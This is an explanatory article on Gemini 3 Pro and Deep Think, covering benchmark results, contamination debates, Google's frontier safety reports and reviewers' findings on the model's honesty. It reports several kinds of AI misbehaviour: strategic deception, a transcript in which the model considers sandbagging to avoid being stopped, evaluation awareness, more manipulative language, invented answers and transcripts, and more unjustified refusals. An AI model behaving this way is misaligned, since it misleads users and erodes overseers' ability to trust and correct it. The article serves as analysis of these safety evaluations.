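# Gemini 3 Pro and Deep Think: benchmark results, safety reports and reception

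## The November 2025 release and its benchmark scores

Gemini 3 Pro is a large language model that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, released on 18 November 2025. It accepts text, images, audio and video and replies in text. Google added it the same day to its Gemini chatbot, Search and its tools for programmers.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), published with the release, describes a model built from scratch rather than adapted from an older Gemini. It is a mixture-of-experts network. Its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) are divided into groups called experts, and each token (a word or part of a word) passes through only some of them. This lets a very large network run with as little computation as a smaller one. The model accepts inputs of up to one million tokens, and its knowledge cutoff is January 2025.

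The model writes out its reasoning, called the chain of thought, before it answers. Deep Think is an optional mode that uses far more computation on each question. Google announced the mode together with Pro but held it back for further safety testing. In *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai (2025) promised it "in the coming weeks" to subscribers of Google AI Ultra, a paid plan, who received it in December 2025. The launch-day Deep Think scores therefore come from a preview that only testers could use.

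### Google's table and the outside rankings

Google published results on twenty benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. It compared the new model with its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and with two leading rivals of that month, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Trying out Gemini 3 Pro with audio transcription*, reproduced the whole table. Four of its rows:

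| Benchmark | What it measures | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (no tools) | Expert-level questions from many academic subjects | 37.5% | 21.6% | 13.7% | 26.5% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 91.9% | 86.4% | 83.4% | 88.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Grid puzzles, each with its own hidden rule | 31.1% | 4.9% | 13.6% | 17.6% |
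| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing real faults in open-source software, one attempt each | 76.2% | 59.6% | 77.2% | 76.3% |

Gemini 3 Pro came first on all of the twenty benchmarks except SWE-bench Verified. Its lead was under a point on a multilingual quiz and on a test of tool use, but much larger on some others. On MathArena Apex, a set of hard contest problems, it scored 23.4%, while none of the other three models passed 2%. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can find its way around a computer screen, it scored 72.7%, about twice Sonnet 4.5's 36.2%.

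Close results could flip when someone other than Google ran the test. Epoch AI's *Gemini 3 Pro*, the research group's profile of the model, reverses Google's order on SWE-bench Verified, with Gemini at 73% and Sonnet 4.5 at 71%. On AIME, a mathematics contest, Google had Gemini one point ahead of GPT-5.1, but Artificial Analysis, a firm that runs its own tests, had GPT-5.1 ahead by 99% to 96%. Testers run models in different software and word their prompts differently, so a gap of a point or two is weak evidence that either model is better.

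Gemini 3 Pro led the overall ranking on LMArena, a site where visitors vote between two anonymous answers and the votes become a chess-style rating. Its preliminary rating of 1501 made it the first model above 1500, according to VentureBeat (2025). The reasoning version of Grok 4.1, which Elon Musk's company xAI had unveiled hours earlier, was rated 1484. Under the usual formula for such ratings, a 17-point lead means that voters would pick Gemini's answer about 52 times in 100.

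Artificial Analysis gave Gemini 3 Pro 73 on an index that combines ten evaluations, against 60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Google Gemini 3 Is the Best Model Ever* puts the lead over GPT-5.1 at three points, calls it the largest gap in a long time, and says the model came first in five of the ten evaluations. Artificial Analysis also measured how often the model made up an answer, and there it did much worse. Epoch AI's index, which also combines many benchmarks into one number, ranked it first of 147 models at release.

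Epoch AI's profile also includes results on tasks closer to paid work, which are more mixed. Sonnet 4.5 is slightly ahead on GDPval, a set of tasks from various occupations (43% to 40%), and both models fail almost all of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Gemini is well ahead on the time horizon calculated by the evaluator METR, at 3 hours 44 minutes against 2 hours 2 minutes. This is the length of task, measured in a skilled person's working time, that a model completes half the time.

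### How an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle works

ARC-AGI-2 drew the most notice. The AI researcher François Chollet devised the original ARC puzzles in 2019 to measure how well a system learns something new, rather than what it already knows. ARC Prize, the foundation he started with Mike Knoop, released the harder second version in March 2025.

Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids. One hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to find that rule and apply it to a fresh grid. People see coloured squares. Language models get rows of digits, one digit per colour. Here is an invented puzzle, much easier than the real ones:

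```
   Example 1            Example 2            Test

2 0 0     2 0 0      3 0 0     3 0 0      8 0 0
0 5 0  →  0 0 0      0 0 0  →  0 0 0      0 5 0  →  ?
0 0 0     0 0 0      0 0 5     0 0 0      0 0 5
0 0 0     0 2 0      0 0 0     0 0 3      0 0 0
```

In both examples, the 5 falls to the bottom of its column and changes to the digit in the grid's top-left corner. It falls two rows in the first example and one in the second, so the distance isn't fixed. The new digit is 2 in one example and 3 in the other. In the test grid, both 5s fall and become 8s, so the bottom row is 0 8 8. A solver doesn't need to know which colours the digits stand for.

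Real grids can have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, with ten possible values per cell, and a puzzle typically includes three example pairs. The solver has two attempts at each test grid and must get every cell right. Each puzzle follows a different rule, so nobody can prepare for a particular one.

Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report in *ARC Prize 2025* that, to help keep the test fair, the foundation scores commercial models on 120 "semi-private" puzzles that it has never published. They acknowledge some risk of leakage, because testing a model like Gemini means sending those puzzles to the company's servers. The foundation scores a public contest using another 120 puzzles that stay fully private.

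Each puzzle in the test was tried by two to ten untrained members of the public, and at least two of them solved it. The average human test-taker, however, scored 60%, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025).

### What the scores cost

Gemini 3 Pro scored 31.1% at a cost of $0.81 a puzzle, or a little under $100 for the set of 120. The Deep Think preview, which could also run code, scored 45.1%. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* that the preview cost 100 times as much.

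Deep Think cost roughly $80 a puzzle, or close to $10,000 for the set. It solved about 54 puzzles and Pro about 37, so each of the 17 extra solutions cost roughly $570. These figures are rough because Google had not announced a price for Deep Think. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* has a footnote for provisional costs "based on Gemini 3 Pro pricing", which presumably covers the Deep Think preview.

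Some of that computation went to questions that did not need it. Chollet and colleagues describe a puzzle from the older and easier ARC-AGI-1 that Pro solved with 96 tokens of reasoning, while Deep Think used 138,000, about as many as a long novel contains. Longer reasoning gives a model room to try ideas and check them, which can help on hard puzzles, but the heavier modes write at length even when the puzzle is easy. This is an extreme case, and one puzzle can't show how common such a gap is.

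### Did the model already know the test?

ARC Prize (2025) thinks that models taking its tests were already familiar with the kind of puzzle, even if they hadn't seen the particular ones in the hidden set. The hidden puzzles resemble the published ones, so a system that has trained on enough published puzzles has already practised the format and the usual sorts of rule. Keeping the test questions secret protects against memorised answers but not against this kind of practice.

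ARC Prize found the evidence in its own checks of Gemini 3. The prompt contained only digits and did not mention ARC or colours, but Deep Think's reasoning included the words "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid.", which match ARC's colour scheme. Nothing about a 3 suggests green, so the association must have come from training, and ARC Prize inferred that ARC data were well represented in the underlying model. It could not tell whether Google had intended this or how much the data had helped.

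The inference looks sound, but it leaves most of the jump unexplained. Knowing the palette isn't enough to solve a puzzle. The original ARC puzzles had also been public since 2019, so Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose knowledge also ends in January 2025, was very probably trained on them too, yet it scored 4.9%. Something else changed between the two models. It may have been reasoning in general, and the rise on MathArena Apex from 0.5% to 23.4% is some evidence for that, or it may have been a great deal of practice on ARC-like puzzles late in training. The model card mentions reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on "multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving data", which is too vague to show which explanation is right.

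Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who helped found OpenAI, had early access to the model and wrote about it in comments that Mowshowitz quotes at length. He wrote that public benchmarks are "quite possible to game" because a team can train on material very similar to the test without copying it. In his view, only self-restraint prevents this, and the pressure to do it is high because "everyone else is doing it". He was not accusing Google in particular, and he liked the model. He advised people to talk to it and wait for results from private tests.

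Results from smaller, independent tests arrived within days. Håvard Ihle, who runs WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, reported that Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.9%, a clear lead, with the best score yet on 7 of the 17 tasks. The model was barely ahead of GPT-5.1 after one try at a task, but almost 10 points ahead after five rounds of feedback. Tuning a model to famous public tests would not obviously produce that pattern on an obscure one. Mowshowitz, who had many complaints about the model, also thought the benchmark results were real.

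A second piece of evidence about test data comes from canary strings, unique runs of characters that benchmark makers put in their files so that AI companies can find the files and exclude them from training. The practice began in 2022 with the BIG-bench benchmark. If a model can recite the string, it was trained on documents containing it. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, a post on an AI discussion forum, reports that Gemini 3 Pro can recite it. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released the same month, can too, and the string had turned up earlier in GPT-4.

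Dave Orr, a product manager for AI at Google, confirmed that the company does not filter on the canary string. Instead, it removes documents that contain the text of benchmark questions. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* calls this the weaker method because it misses any benchmark that Google did not think to look for. A commenter under the post, apparently Orr again, argues that the method is stronger because it catches copied questions on pages that have no canary string. The commenter would prefer to do both, as would Mowshowitz.

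Each filter catches documents that the other misses, so it is hard to see why a company would use only one. But the recited string is weak evidence about the scores. People quote it in blog posts about AI testing, so a model can learn it without seeing any test questions, and it has no particular connection with ARC. The colour names are better evidence because they come from the test in question.

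### From 31% to a solved benchmark

The first big advance on ARC-AGI-2 after the launch came soon and used Gemini 3 Pro itself. Poetiq, a start-up, built a loop in which the model writes a program to solve a puzzle, the system runs the program and checks the result, and the model corrects its errors and tries again. ARC Prize verified a score of 54% at about $31 a puzzle, which beat the Deep Think preview at well under half the cost, with no change to the model. Gemini 3 Pro already had much of the ability needed to solve these puzzles, but a single pass did not bring it out.

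The method also worked with other companies' models. Poetiq reported similar accuracy with Claude Opus 4.5 at about twice the cost, and The Decoder reported on 25 December that Poetiq had reached 75% with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 for under $8 a puzzle. The 75% score comes from the published puzzles, on which models tend to do better than on the hidden ones.

In February 2026 Google upgraded Deep Think. Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* gives its score as 84.6%, which ARC Prize verified; the cost was $13.62 a puzzle. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the successor to Gemini 3 Pro, scored 77.1% the same month at $0.96 a puzzle. Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31% three months earlier at nearly the same price. By November 2026 the best score in Epoch AI's listing was 95%.

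Small systems also caught up. In the foundation's annual contest, entrants get a computing budget of $50 for 120 puzzles, and the 2025 winner scored 24% on the fully private set. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won the next contest with 91.25%, and that four teams passed the 85% mark the foundation had set for its grand prize. In December 2025, ARC Prize had judged that accuracy on this format had become mostly an engineering problem, while solving the puzzles cheaply still needed new ideas, but both problems were solved within a year.

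Its successor, ARC-AGI-3, came out on 25 March 2026 and replaces the static grids with 135 small turn-based games that have no instructions. The player has to work out the goal of each game by pressing buttons and seeing what happens, then reach it, using what it learned in one level to play the next. At first the leading models could hardly play. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, from May 2026, GPT-5.5 scores 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scores 0.18%. The models would notice that a button rotated an object, for instance, but never work out what the rotation was for, or they would mistake the game for Tetris.

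Part of the problem was the test software. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) describes the effect of letting GPT-5.6 Sol keep its earlier reasoning from one move to the next and condense a long history. ARC Prize now reports scores under two setups. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write, while a "provider adapter" also lets it keep its hidden reasoning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with the adapter, and that it needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

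Faisal reports that by December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% with an adapter and 70.3% without one. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score under the standard setup, at 81.2%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with an adapter but 49.8% under the standard setup, which ARC Prize uses to compare companies. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas, whereas earlier versions could be solved by applying known ones.

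## What Google's safety reports tested and disclosed

Google documented Gemini 3 Pro much better than its predecessor. It launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, a short document describing the model, how the company tested it and its known limits. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, pointed out that Google had promised such documents. At the White House in July 2023, it pledged to publish a report for every major release that went beyond the state of the art, and it made similar promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Google answered that a card was "forthcoming".

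The card came out weeks after the launch and was six pages long. According to Fortune, the policy adviser Kevin Bankston found its safety information "meager", while Google called the accusation that it had broken promises "inaccurate".

Google released an eight-page model card for Gemini 3 Pro at launch. That month it also published the 25-page *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* on its tests for severe risks (Google DeepMind, 2025). The report concluded that the model had reached none of Google's Critical Capability Levels and was acceptable to release. Mowshowitz reviewed both documents in *Gemini 3: Model Card and Safety Framework Report*. He didn't see a "frontier safety problem" either, but he complained that Google had left out much of what a reader would need to check its conclusions.

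### From threat model to release

The Frontier Safety Framework is Google DeepMind's set of rules for testing its strongest models for severe risks and acting on the results. The first version dates from May 2024. The third version, *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025), applied to Gemini 3 Pro.

The process starts with a threat model, an account of how an AI system could contribute to severe harm. For cyberattacks, Google studied more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the past 15 years and split each into phases. It then asked specialists what each phase had cost the attackers and how much of the work AI could take over.

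Google derives Critical Capability Levels from these scenarios. These are the levels of ability at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The levels are described broadly, so Google uses narrower tests, called early-warning evaluations, to judge how close a model is to reaching them. Each test has an alert threshold. A model that crosses it may reach the critical level before the next assessment, so experts examine the model more closely and Google decides how to respond.

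Google may release a model that is below every critical level. If a model has reached a critical level for misuse, Google must write a safety case arguing that its safeguards have reduced the risk enough, and an internal body must approve that case before release. Google may take into account that other companies already offer similar abilities with weaker safeguards. It acknowledges that its assessments involve "some level of subjective analysis".

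### Cyberattacks and weapons

Gemini 3 Pro exceeded an alert threshold only in cybersecurity, where Gemini 2.5 Pro had already crossed it. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard hacking exercises in Google's older cybersecurity test, up from 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models.

Google gave Gemini 3 Pro 75 attempts at each exercise and counted a single success as a solution. A model with a 5% chance of success per attempt would solve an exercise about 98% of the time, so the result shows only that Gemini 3 Pro can solve the exercises occasionally. The comparison with older models is also uneven, because Gemini 2.5 Pro had 100 attempts at each exercise but fewer tools and fewer steps per attempt.

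Gemini 3 Pro stayed below the critical level because it completed none of a newer set of 13 exercises, each of which simulates a whole attack with several stages. Mowshowitz found it suspicious that the model had passed the old test and Google was now relying on a new one that it hadn't shown to readers. Replacing a test that a model has nearly mastered is sensible, and Google says it built the harder set because it expected this. But a score of 0 out of 13 doesn't show how far the model got in each exercise.

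Two of the 11 solutions on the older hacking test used shortcuts that the designers had not intended. Google's experts judged that these made the exercises only slightly easier and that the model could probably have solved them properly. Mowshowitz found the shortcuts "more rather than less troubling". He believes that Gemini 3 Pro gives attackers substantial help and that Google plays this down. He bases this partly on Anthropic's recent reports of cyberattacks, which are indirect evidence about a Google model.

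The dispute over chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons is about the threshold. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert threshold, and for a while Google could not rule out that it had also reached the critical level. Google then changed its method to weigh expected real-world harm more heavily than ability alone. Under the new method, Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the alert threshold, although it beat Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on some biology questions and showed no significant change on others. The change of method may well be justified, but Google didn't disclose the old or new threshold.

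Google's main evidence comes from experts who questioned the model. They found that its answers were mostly accurate but added little to what is already on the web, and were not detailed enough to be useful to people with modest resources. The model's main benefit was saving time. Outside testers reached similar conclusions.

Mowshowitz accepts this for now, but he worries that Google is relying on the model's lack of practical laboratory knowledge and has no good plan for noticing when that changes. A trial could help address this. Google consulted early results from one, in which an outside laboratory tested whether language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, help novices with laboratory work. Google published none of those results, but it may not have had the right to, because an industry body had helped pay for the trial.

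### Persuasion

Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to the third version of the framework. Mowshowitz credits the company for this, because the other major laboratories don't treat manipulation as a top-level threat.

Google recruited 610 people in Britain through an online platform. One group of 421 discussed a topic with a chatbot instructed to persuade them and given a list of manipulative techniques it could use. The other 189 read flashcards with common arguments on the topic. Google measured how much people's opinions changed, and whether they would sign a petition or give money to a related cause.

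Google published the results as odds ratios, which compare the odds of a change among chatbot users with the odds among flashcard readers. Mowshowitz objects that the two he cites, 3.44 and 3.57, could mean almost anything without the underlying rates. His objection is sound, because a ratio of 3.57 means that 3.5% of chatbot users change their minds if 1% of flashcard readers do, but 78% if half of the readers do. The earlier study that Google drew on did include its rates.

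Google found no significant difference in persuasive power between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and says neither came near an alert threshold. Mowshowitz thinks the difference in belief change looks real and that the study was too small to confirm it. He also notes that the instructions to persuade and the list of tricks were given to the chatbot together, so nobody can tell how much the tricks added.

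In a separate test with simulated users, Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative language more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even when its only instruction was to help the user decide. Google did not report how often either model did this. Mowshowitz infers that the numbers must be bad, but legal caution could also explain why Google left them out.

### AI research and human control

One critical level for AI research describes a model that could replace any Google team working on AI capabilities, at about the same cost. Google used RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning tasks that take people several hours, to test how close Gemini 3 Pro was to this level. It ran five of the seven tasks, leaving out the two that need internet access. The model had 16 two-hour attempts at each task, and Google counted the best attempt on four of the five.

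Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports an average score of 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro, where 1 equals a human expert's solution. Google called the model's overall result "substantially below the alert threshold", so the threshold must be well above the human solution, but Google has not published it.

Mowshowitz agreed that the model was not close to posing a serious risk here. He noted that it beat the human score on two tasks in two hours, compared with a human's eight, though that comparison leaves out the 16 attempts. RE-Bench covers only a small part of what researchers do, and Google argues that a model is unlikely to speed up AI research while its scores there "remain low". Mowshowitz does not question this argument, but it is weak because the model's average score matches that of a human expert's solution, which is hard to call low.

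The last area, misalignment, concerns models that might act against the wishes of the people overseeing them. Google treats it as exploratory, so no release decision depends on it. Gemini 3 Pro passed 3 of 11 tests of situational awareness, the ability to work out facts about its own setting and use them. It also passed 1 of 4 tests of stealth, which check whether a model can pursue an assigned goal without its overseers noticing. Mowshowitz thinks "misalignment" is the wrong heading, because these abilities make a misaligned model more dangerous but don't show whether a model is misaligned.

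Outside testers examined the model's behaviour in settings where it could gain something by deceiving people, and found "a substantial propensity for strategic deception" in certain limited circumstances. Google did not name the testers, describe the circumstances or give a rate. Its own experts concluded that the behaviour could affect users in rare cases when the model works as an agent. They thought severe harm was "very unlikely" because the model was not good enough at stealth and situational awareness.

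Mowshowitz agrees that the deception is not a catastrophic risk, but disagrees with Google's reason. He argues that a highly capable, badly misaligned model could do great harm without being good at stealth, and that clumsy deception still hurts people who rely on the answers. Google's reason also holds only while the scores stay low. Three months later, Gemini 3.1 Pro, tested in Deep Think mode, succeeded almost every time on three situational-awareness tests that no earlier model had solved consistently, though its stealth results had barely changed.

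### Reading the model's reasoning

One way to guard against a model having hidden aims is to read its chain of thought. Google DeepMind found that 99.98% of Gemini 3 Pro's chain-of-thought transcripts appeared comprehensible and 99.85% appeared informative about the answer. The full example it printed was for an easy question about which animals swim better than they fly.

Mowshowitz points out that readable reasoning may not be faithful, meaning it may not show what actually produced the answer. For example, a model could guess which answer the user hopes for, then write a tidy argument for it. The argument would be understandable and consistent with the answer, but it would leave out the guess that produced it.

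Training can make this worse, because a model rewarded for reasoning that looks good may learn to produce it whether or not it is accurate. Google says it mostly avoids this by calculating rewards without looking at the reasoning, though it does penalise length and mentions "some minor exceptions" that it doesn't specify. It concludes that the chain of thought is accurate on tasks that the model can't solve without reasoning. That is plausible, since the model has to use at least some of the written steps to solve such tasks, but the two percentages don't establish it.

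The transcripts also contained signs of evaluation awareness, a model's belief that someone is testing it. In one test, the model wrote that the task was "likely a test of my ability to modify my own environment". During training, it expressed suspicion that a long conversation existed only to check whether it remembered the first instruction. When a situation seemed contradictory or impossible, its writing sometimes became emotional. In one case it wrote "My trust in reality is fading" and added an emoticon of a figure flipping a table.

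Evaluation awareness matters because a model that recognizes a test may behave differently during it. Google looked for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance to avoid looking dangerous, and reported no examples. In one transcript that Google published, however, the model considered whether to "sandbag" so that nobody would stop it, then decided against it.

### The content-safety table

The model card also covers more ordinary harms, such as hate speech and dangerous advice. Google ran automated tests and published only the change from the previous model. It did the same for Gemini 3.1 Pro:

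| Test | Gemini 3 Pro against 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro against 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, text | −10.4% | +0.10% (non-egregious) |
| Safety, several languages | +0.2% (non-egregious) | +0.11% (non-egregious) |
| Safety, images | +3.1% (non-egregious) | −0.33% |
| Tone of refusals | +7.9% | +0.02% |
| Unjustified refusals | +3.7% (non-egregious) | −0.08% |

The minus 10.4% is almost certainly an improvement, although Google DeepMind introduces the figures as increases or decreases "in performance", which would make it a large loss. Google uses the word "non-egregious" for losses that its staff have checked by hand, and in both columns that word appears only beside plus signs. Google also explains in a footnote that a plus is good for tone, which it would have little reason to do if a plus were good everywhere.

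On this reading, Gemini 3 Pro broke Google's content rules less often in text and somewhat more often with images. It also refused more requests without good reason, which disappointed Mowshowitz. The size of the improvement in text is still unclear because it depends on the starting rate. A fall of 10.4 points from 12% would nearly remove the problem, while the same fall from 50% would leave most of it.

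### How much Google held back

Google published some unflattering material, including the deception finding, the rise in manipulative language and strange lines from the model's reasoning. It also gave sample sizes and attempt counts, and explained why its cyber scores are not strictly comparable across models.

Mowshowitz's charge is strongest on manipulation and safeguards. Publishing the share of people who changed their minds would not help an attacker. Google also says that teams inside and outside the company keep trying to break its safeguards, but not how often they succeed. It has a better excuse on weapons, because details of what a model gets right could be dangerous. Even there, others have published more. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares seven companies, rated the detail of Google's biological and chemical reporting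 for Gemini 2.5 Pro "moderate" and Anthropic's for Claude 4 Opus "high".

Without the missing numbers, readers have to take several of Google's conclusions on trust. Their absence does not show that Google's decision to release the model was wrong, and Mowshowitz did not think it was. Outside tests can provide some of the missing information. In the Center for AI Safety's comparison, for example, Gemini did worse than its rivals.

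### Deep Think and the later reports

Deep Think got even less space. The model card has one sentence on its content-safety results and one on its severe-risk results. Both call the results "consistent with the original Gemini 3 Pro assessment", and the card gives no scores for either. That is little detail for a mode that did so much better than Pro on ARC-AGI-2.

Google published no safety results when it upgraded Deep Think in February 2026. It included them later that month in the model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model behind the upgrade, but did not publish a separate report for Deep Think. After April 2026, Google DeepMind's page of full safety reports still listed only the Gemini 3 Pro report.

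For the Gemini 3.1 Pro card, Google DeepMind ran its full set of severe-risk tests, mostly in Deep Think mode, and summarised them in about two pages. The model reached no critical level. Its RE-Bench average rose to 1.27, still below the unpublished threshold. Its cyber abilities had grown, but Google did not say how many exercises the model had solved. After accounting for the cost of computation, Google found that Deep Think did considerably worse on cyber than the ordinary mode, and more computation did not make it more capable. Google referred readers to the Gemini 3 Pro report for more detail, but that report describes an older model.

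Google DeepMind released version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) on 17 April. It introduced Tracked Capability Levels for risks that are significant but less than severe. One covers stealth and situational awareness, and is worded almost the same as a critical level that was "illustrative only" in version 3.0. A model that reaches that level now needs regular risk assessments, which also cover risky uses inside Google. Version 3.1 also lists computation among the things Google should vary in its tests, which matters for a mode like Deep Think. It also lets Google move an alert threshold after a model has crossed it, if the risk is acceptable and the critical level is still distant.

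In October 2026 Google published the much longer *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google DeepMind, 2026), which runs to more than 90 pages. It has sections on how well the safeguards resist attempts to break them, on deliberate underperformance and on cheating. Google found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research, but reported that some parts of the work were becoming automated, with humans still involved.

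## What reviewers found about the model's honesty and character

Mowshowitz published his review of the model's behaviour on 24 November 2025, six days after the launch. He thought Gemini 3 Pro was the model most likely to give a right answer, and he made it his default. But he complained that when it doesn't have one, it is so focused on the goals of its training that it produces whatever answer seems likely to please. He said it may invent a fact, flatter the user, answer a more common question than the one asked, or drop details that spoil a neat story.

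The phrase in his title, "a vast intelligence with no spine", came from the model. A user had been asking it about consciousness and about research on whether language models can observe their own workings. When the user suggested that it was being sycophantic, or telling people what they seemed to want to hear, it agreed. In the same conversation, it first denied being conscious, then claimed that it was conscious and that Google had tortured it during training.

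The model's admission that it doesn't hold to its positions proves little, because a model that agrees with whatever a user hints at would agree with that too. Mowshowitz made the same point. Its changes of position are better evidence because they are behaviour rather than self-description, but they come from one conversation about a question that nobody knows how to settle.

### Guessing instead of declining

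AA-Omniscience, a test that Artificial Analysis launched the same month, puts numbers on the habit of inventing facts. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 short factual questions on 42 topics, hard enough that only an expert should know the answers. The model gets no search engine or other tools. Its instructions tell it to answer only if it is confident, because declining is better than being wrong. A second model marks each answer as correct, partly correct, wrong or not attempted, which gives three figures:

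```
accuracy           = correct / all questions
hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly correct + declined)
index              = 100 × (correct − wrong) / all questions
```

Gemini 3 Pro answered 53% of the questions correctly. Its hallucination rate was 88%, meaning that it gave a wrong answer to 88% of the remaining questions, or about 41 of every 100 asked. On the others it declined or was partly correct. Its index score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 13, the highest of any model (the rounded figures here give 12). According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, only four of the 40 models scored above zero.

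The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among only the questions a model did not answer correctly. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* defines it as the share of all answers that were wrong, which can't be right for a model that also answers more than half the questions correctly. The rate was 51% for GPT-5.1 and 48% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. At GPT-5.1's rate, Gemini would have given about 24 wrong answers instead of 41 on the 47 questions it missed.

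The other rows in this table follow from figures that Jackson and colleagues published for older models:

| Per 100 questions | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly correct | Correct minus wrong | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53 | 41 | 6 | 12 | 88% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36 | 31 | 33 | 5 | 49% |
| Grok 4 | 39 | 39 | 22 | 0 | 64% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | 22 | 62 | −6 | 26% |
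| GPT-5 (high) | 39 | 49 | 12 | −10 | 81% |

Gemini ranks first despite its reckless guessing because it answers far more questions correctly. Haiku answers few correctly but is fairly good at identifying the questions it can't answer.

The index subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one, but Gemini's lead doesn't depend on that weighting. Its total stays above zero until a wrong answer counts about 1.3 times as much as a right one, while Claude 4.1 Opus falls to zero at about 1.2 and the others sooner. Above about 1.3, a user would do better to ask none of the five models questions this hard. In medicine or law, the ratio can easily be higher than that. When a model declines to answer, the user also knows to look elsewhere, whereas Gemini's 41 wrong answers look much like its 53 right ones.

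Elicit, a company whose software answers questions from research papers, found a similar trade-off. Its co-founder Andreas Stuhlmüller reported that Gemini correctly answered about 95% of the questions in an internal test, compared with 90% for Elicit's existing system. But 6% of the time Gemini wrongly claimed that a paper did not contain the answer, which the existing system never did. If both figures cover the same questions, this accounts for nearly all of Gemini's errors. Elicit also found that Gemini played down disagreement between studies. On hydrocortisone for septic shock, it mentioned two major trials that contradict each other without explaining why they differ. Elicit gave no sample size, but it had good reason to get the comparison right because it was choosing a model for its own product.

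Some of the user reports Mowshowitz collected look worse than guessing. Ed Hendel asked for a transcript of an audio file and got an entirely invented conversation. The visible reasoning showed no sign of trouble with the file, and the model said it couldn't read audio only when Hendel asked. Gemini 3 Pro does accept audio, so that claim may also have been false.

A hallucination is a false statement that a model makes because it lacks the right information. In deception, the model has that information but states something else. Hendel's transcript could show either, and AA-Omniscience can't distinguish them because it records only whether an answer was wrong.

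Google's next models had mixed results on the same test. The smaller Gemini 3 Flash had a hallucination rate of 91%, according to TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart*. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave fewer wrong answers than Gemini 3 Pro, though its accuracy was about the same, at 55% compared with 56% in a March 2026 listing by Artificial Analysis. In April, Artificial Analysis had GPT-5.5 slightly ahead on accuracy, at 57%, and a version of Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate, at 17%. Artificial Analysis now runs version 1.1 of the test, so scores for newer models may not be comparable with these.

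### Disbelief about the date

The best-known story about the model comes from an early session in which Karpathy could not convince it that the year was 2025. When he showed it articles and images as proof, it accused him of making them with AI and listed the supposed "dead giveaways". He then noticed that he had forgotten to turn on its search tool. Once he turned it on, the model looked up the date and accepted that he was right.

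A model whose training data end in January 2025 cannot know the current date by itself, so some doubt is reasonable, but it is unreasonable to dismiss every piece of evidence. Karpathy thought he might have had an earlier version with outdated instructions, which makes his session weak evidence about the released model, but other users soon reported the same behavior.

Alice Blair, who writes a newsletter about AI, asked the released model to edit her work. The summary of its chain of thought showed it treating her reporting as "a purely fictional scenario", partly because it did not believe that GPT-5 existed. It then returned the edits without mentioning this. Blair also reported that it often put the chance that it was in a simulated environment above 99%. When she asked it during a casual coding task how likely it was that someone was evaluating it, its answers ranged from 10% to 65%.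 These answers deserve less weight than the newsletter case, because her question introduced the idea of evaluation.

Blair guesses that Google trained the model so heavily on evaluations that it came to expect one everywhere. This habit may also have raised its test scores, in which case Google DeepMind would have had little reason to remove it. Google's report of similar suspicions during training fits her account, but nobody outside the company can check the cause.

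The problem lasted for months. In *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (2026), a user describes asking in February who led the US Department of War. The model gave the correct name, but its reasoning had dismissed the news reports it found as "alternate reality or satire". The user found that it nearly always reached a reasonable answer, so the problem mainly wasted time and computation. Unlike Blair, a commenter suggested that Google may have taught the model to distrust surprising text by training it to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document. Both explanations are guesses, and none of these users measured how often the problem occurs.

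### Flattery and bluntness

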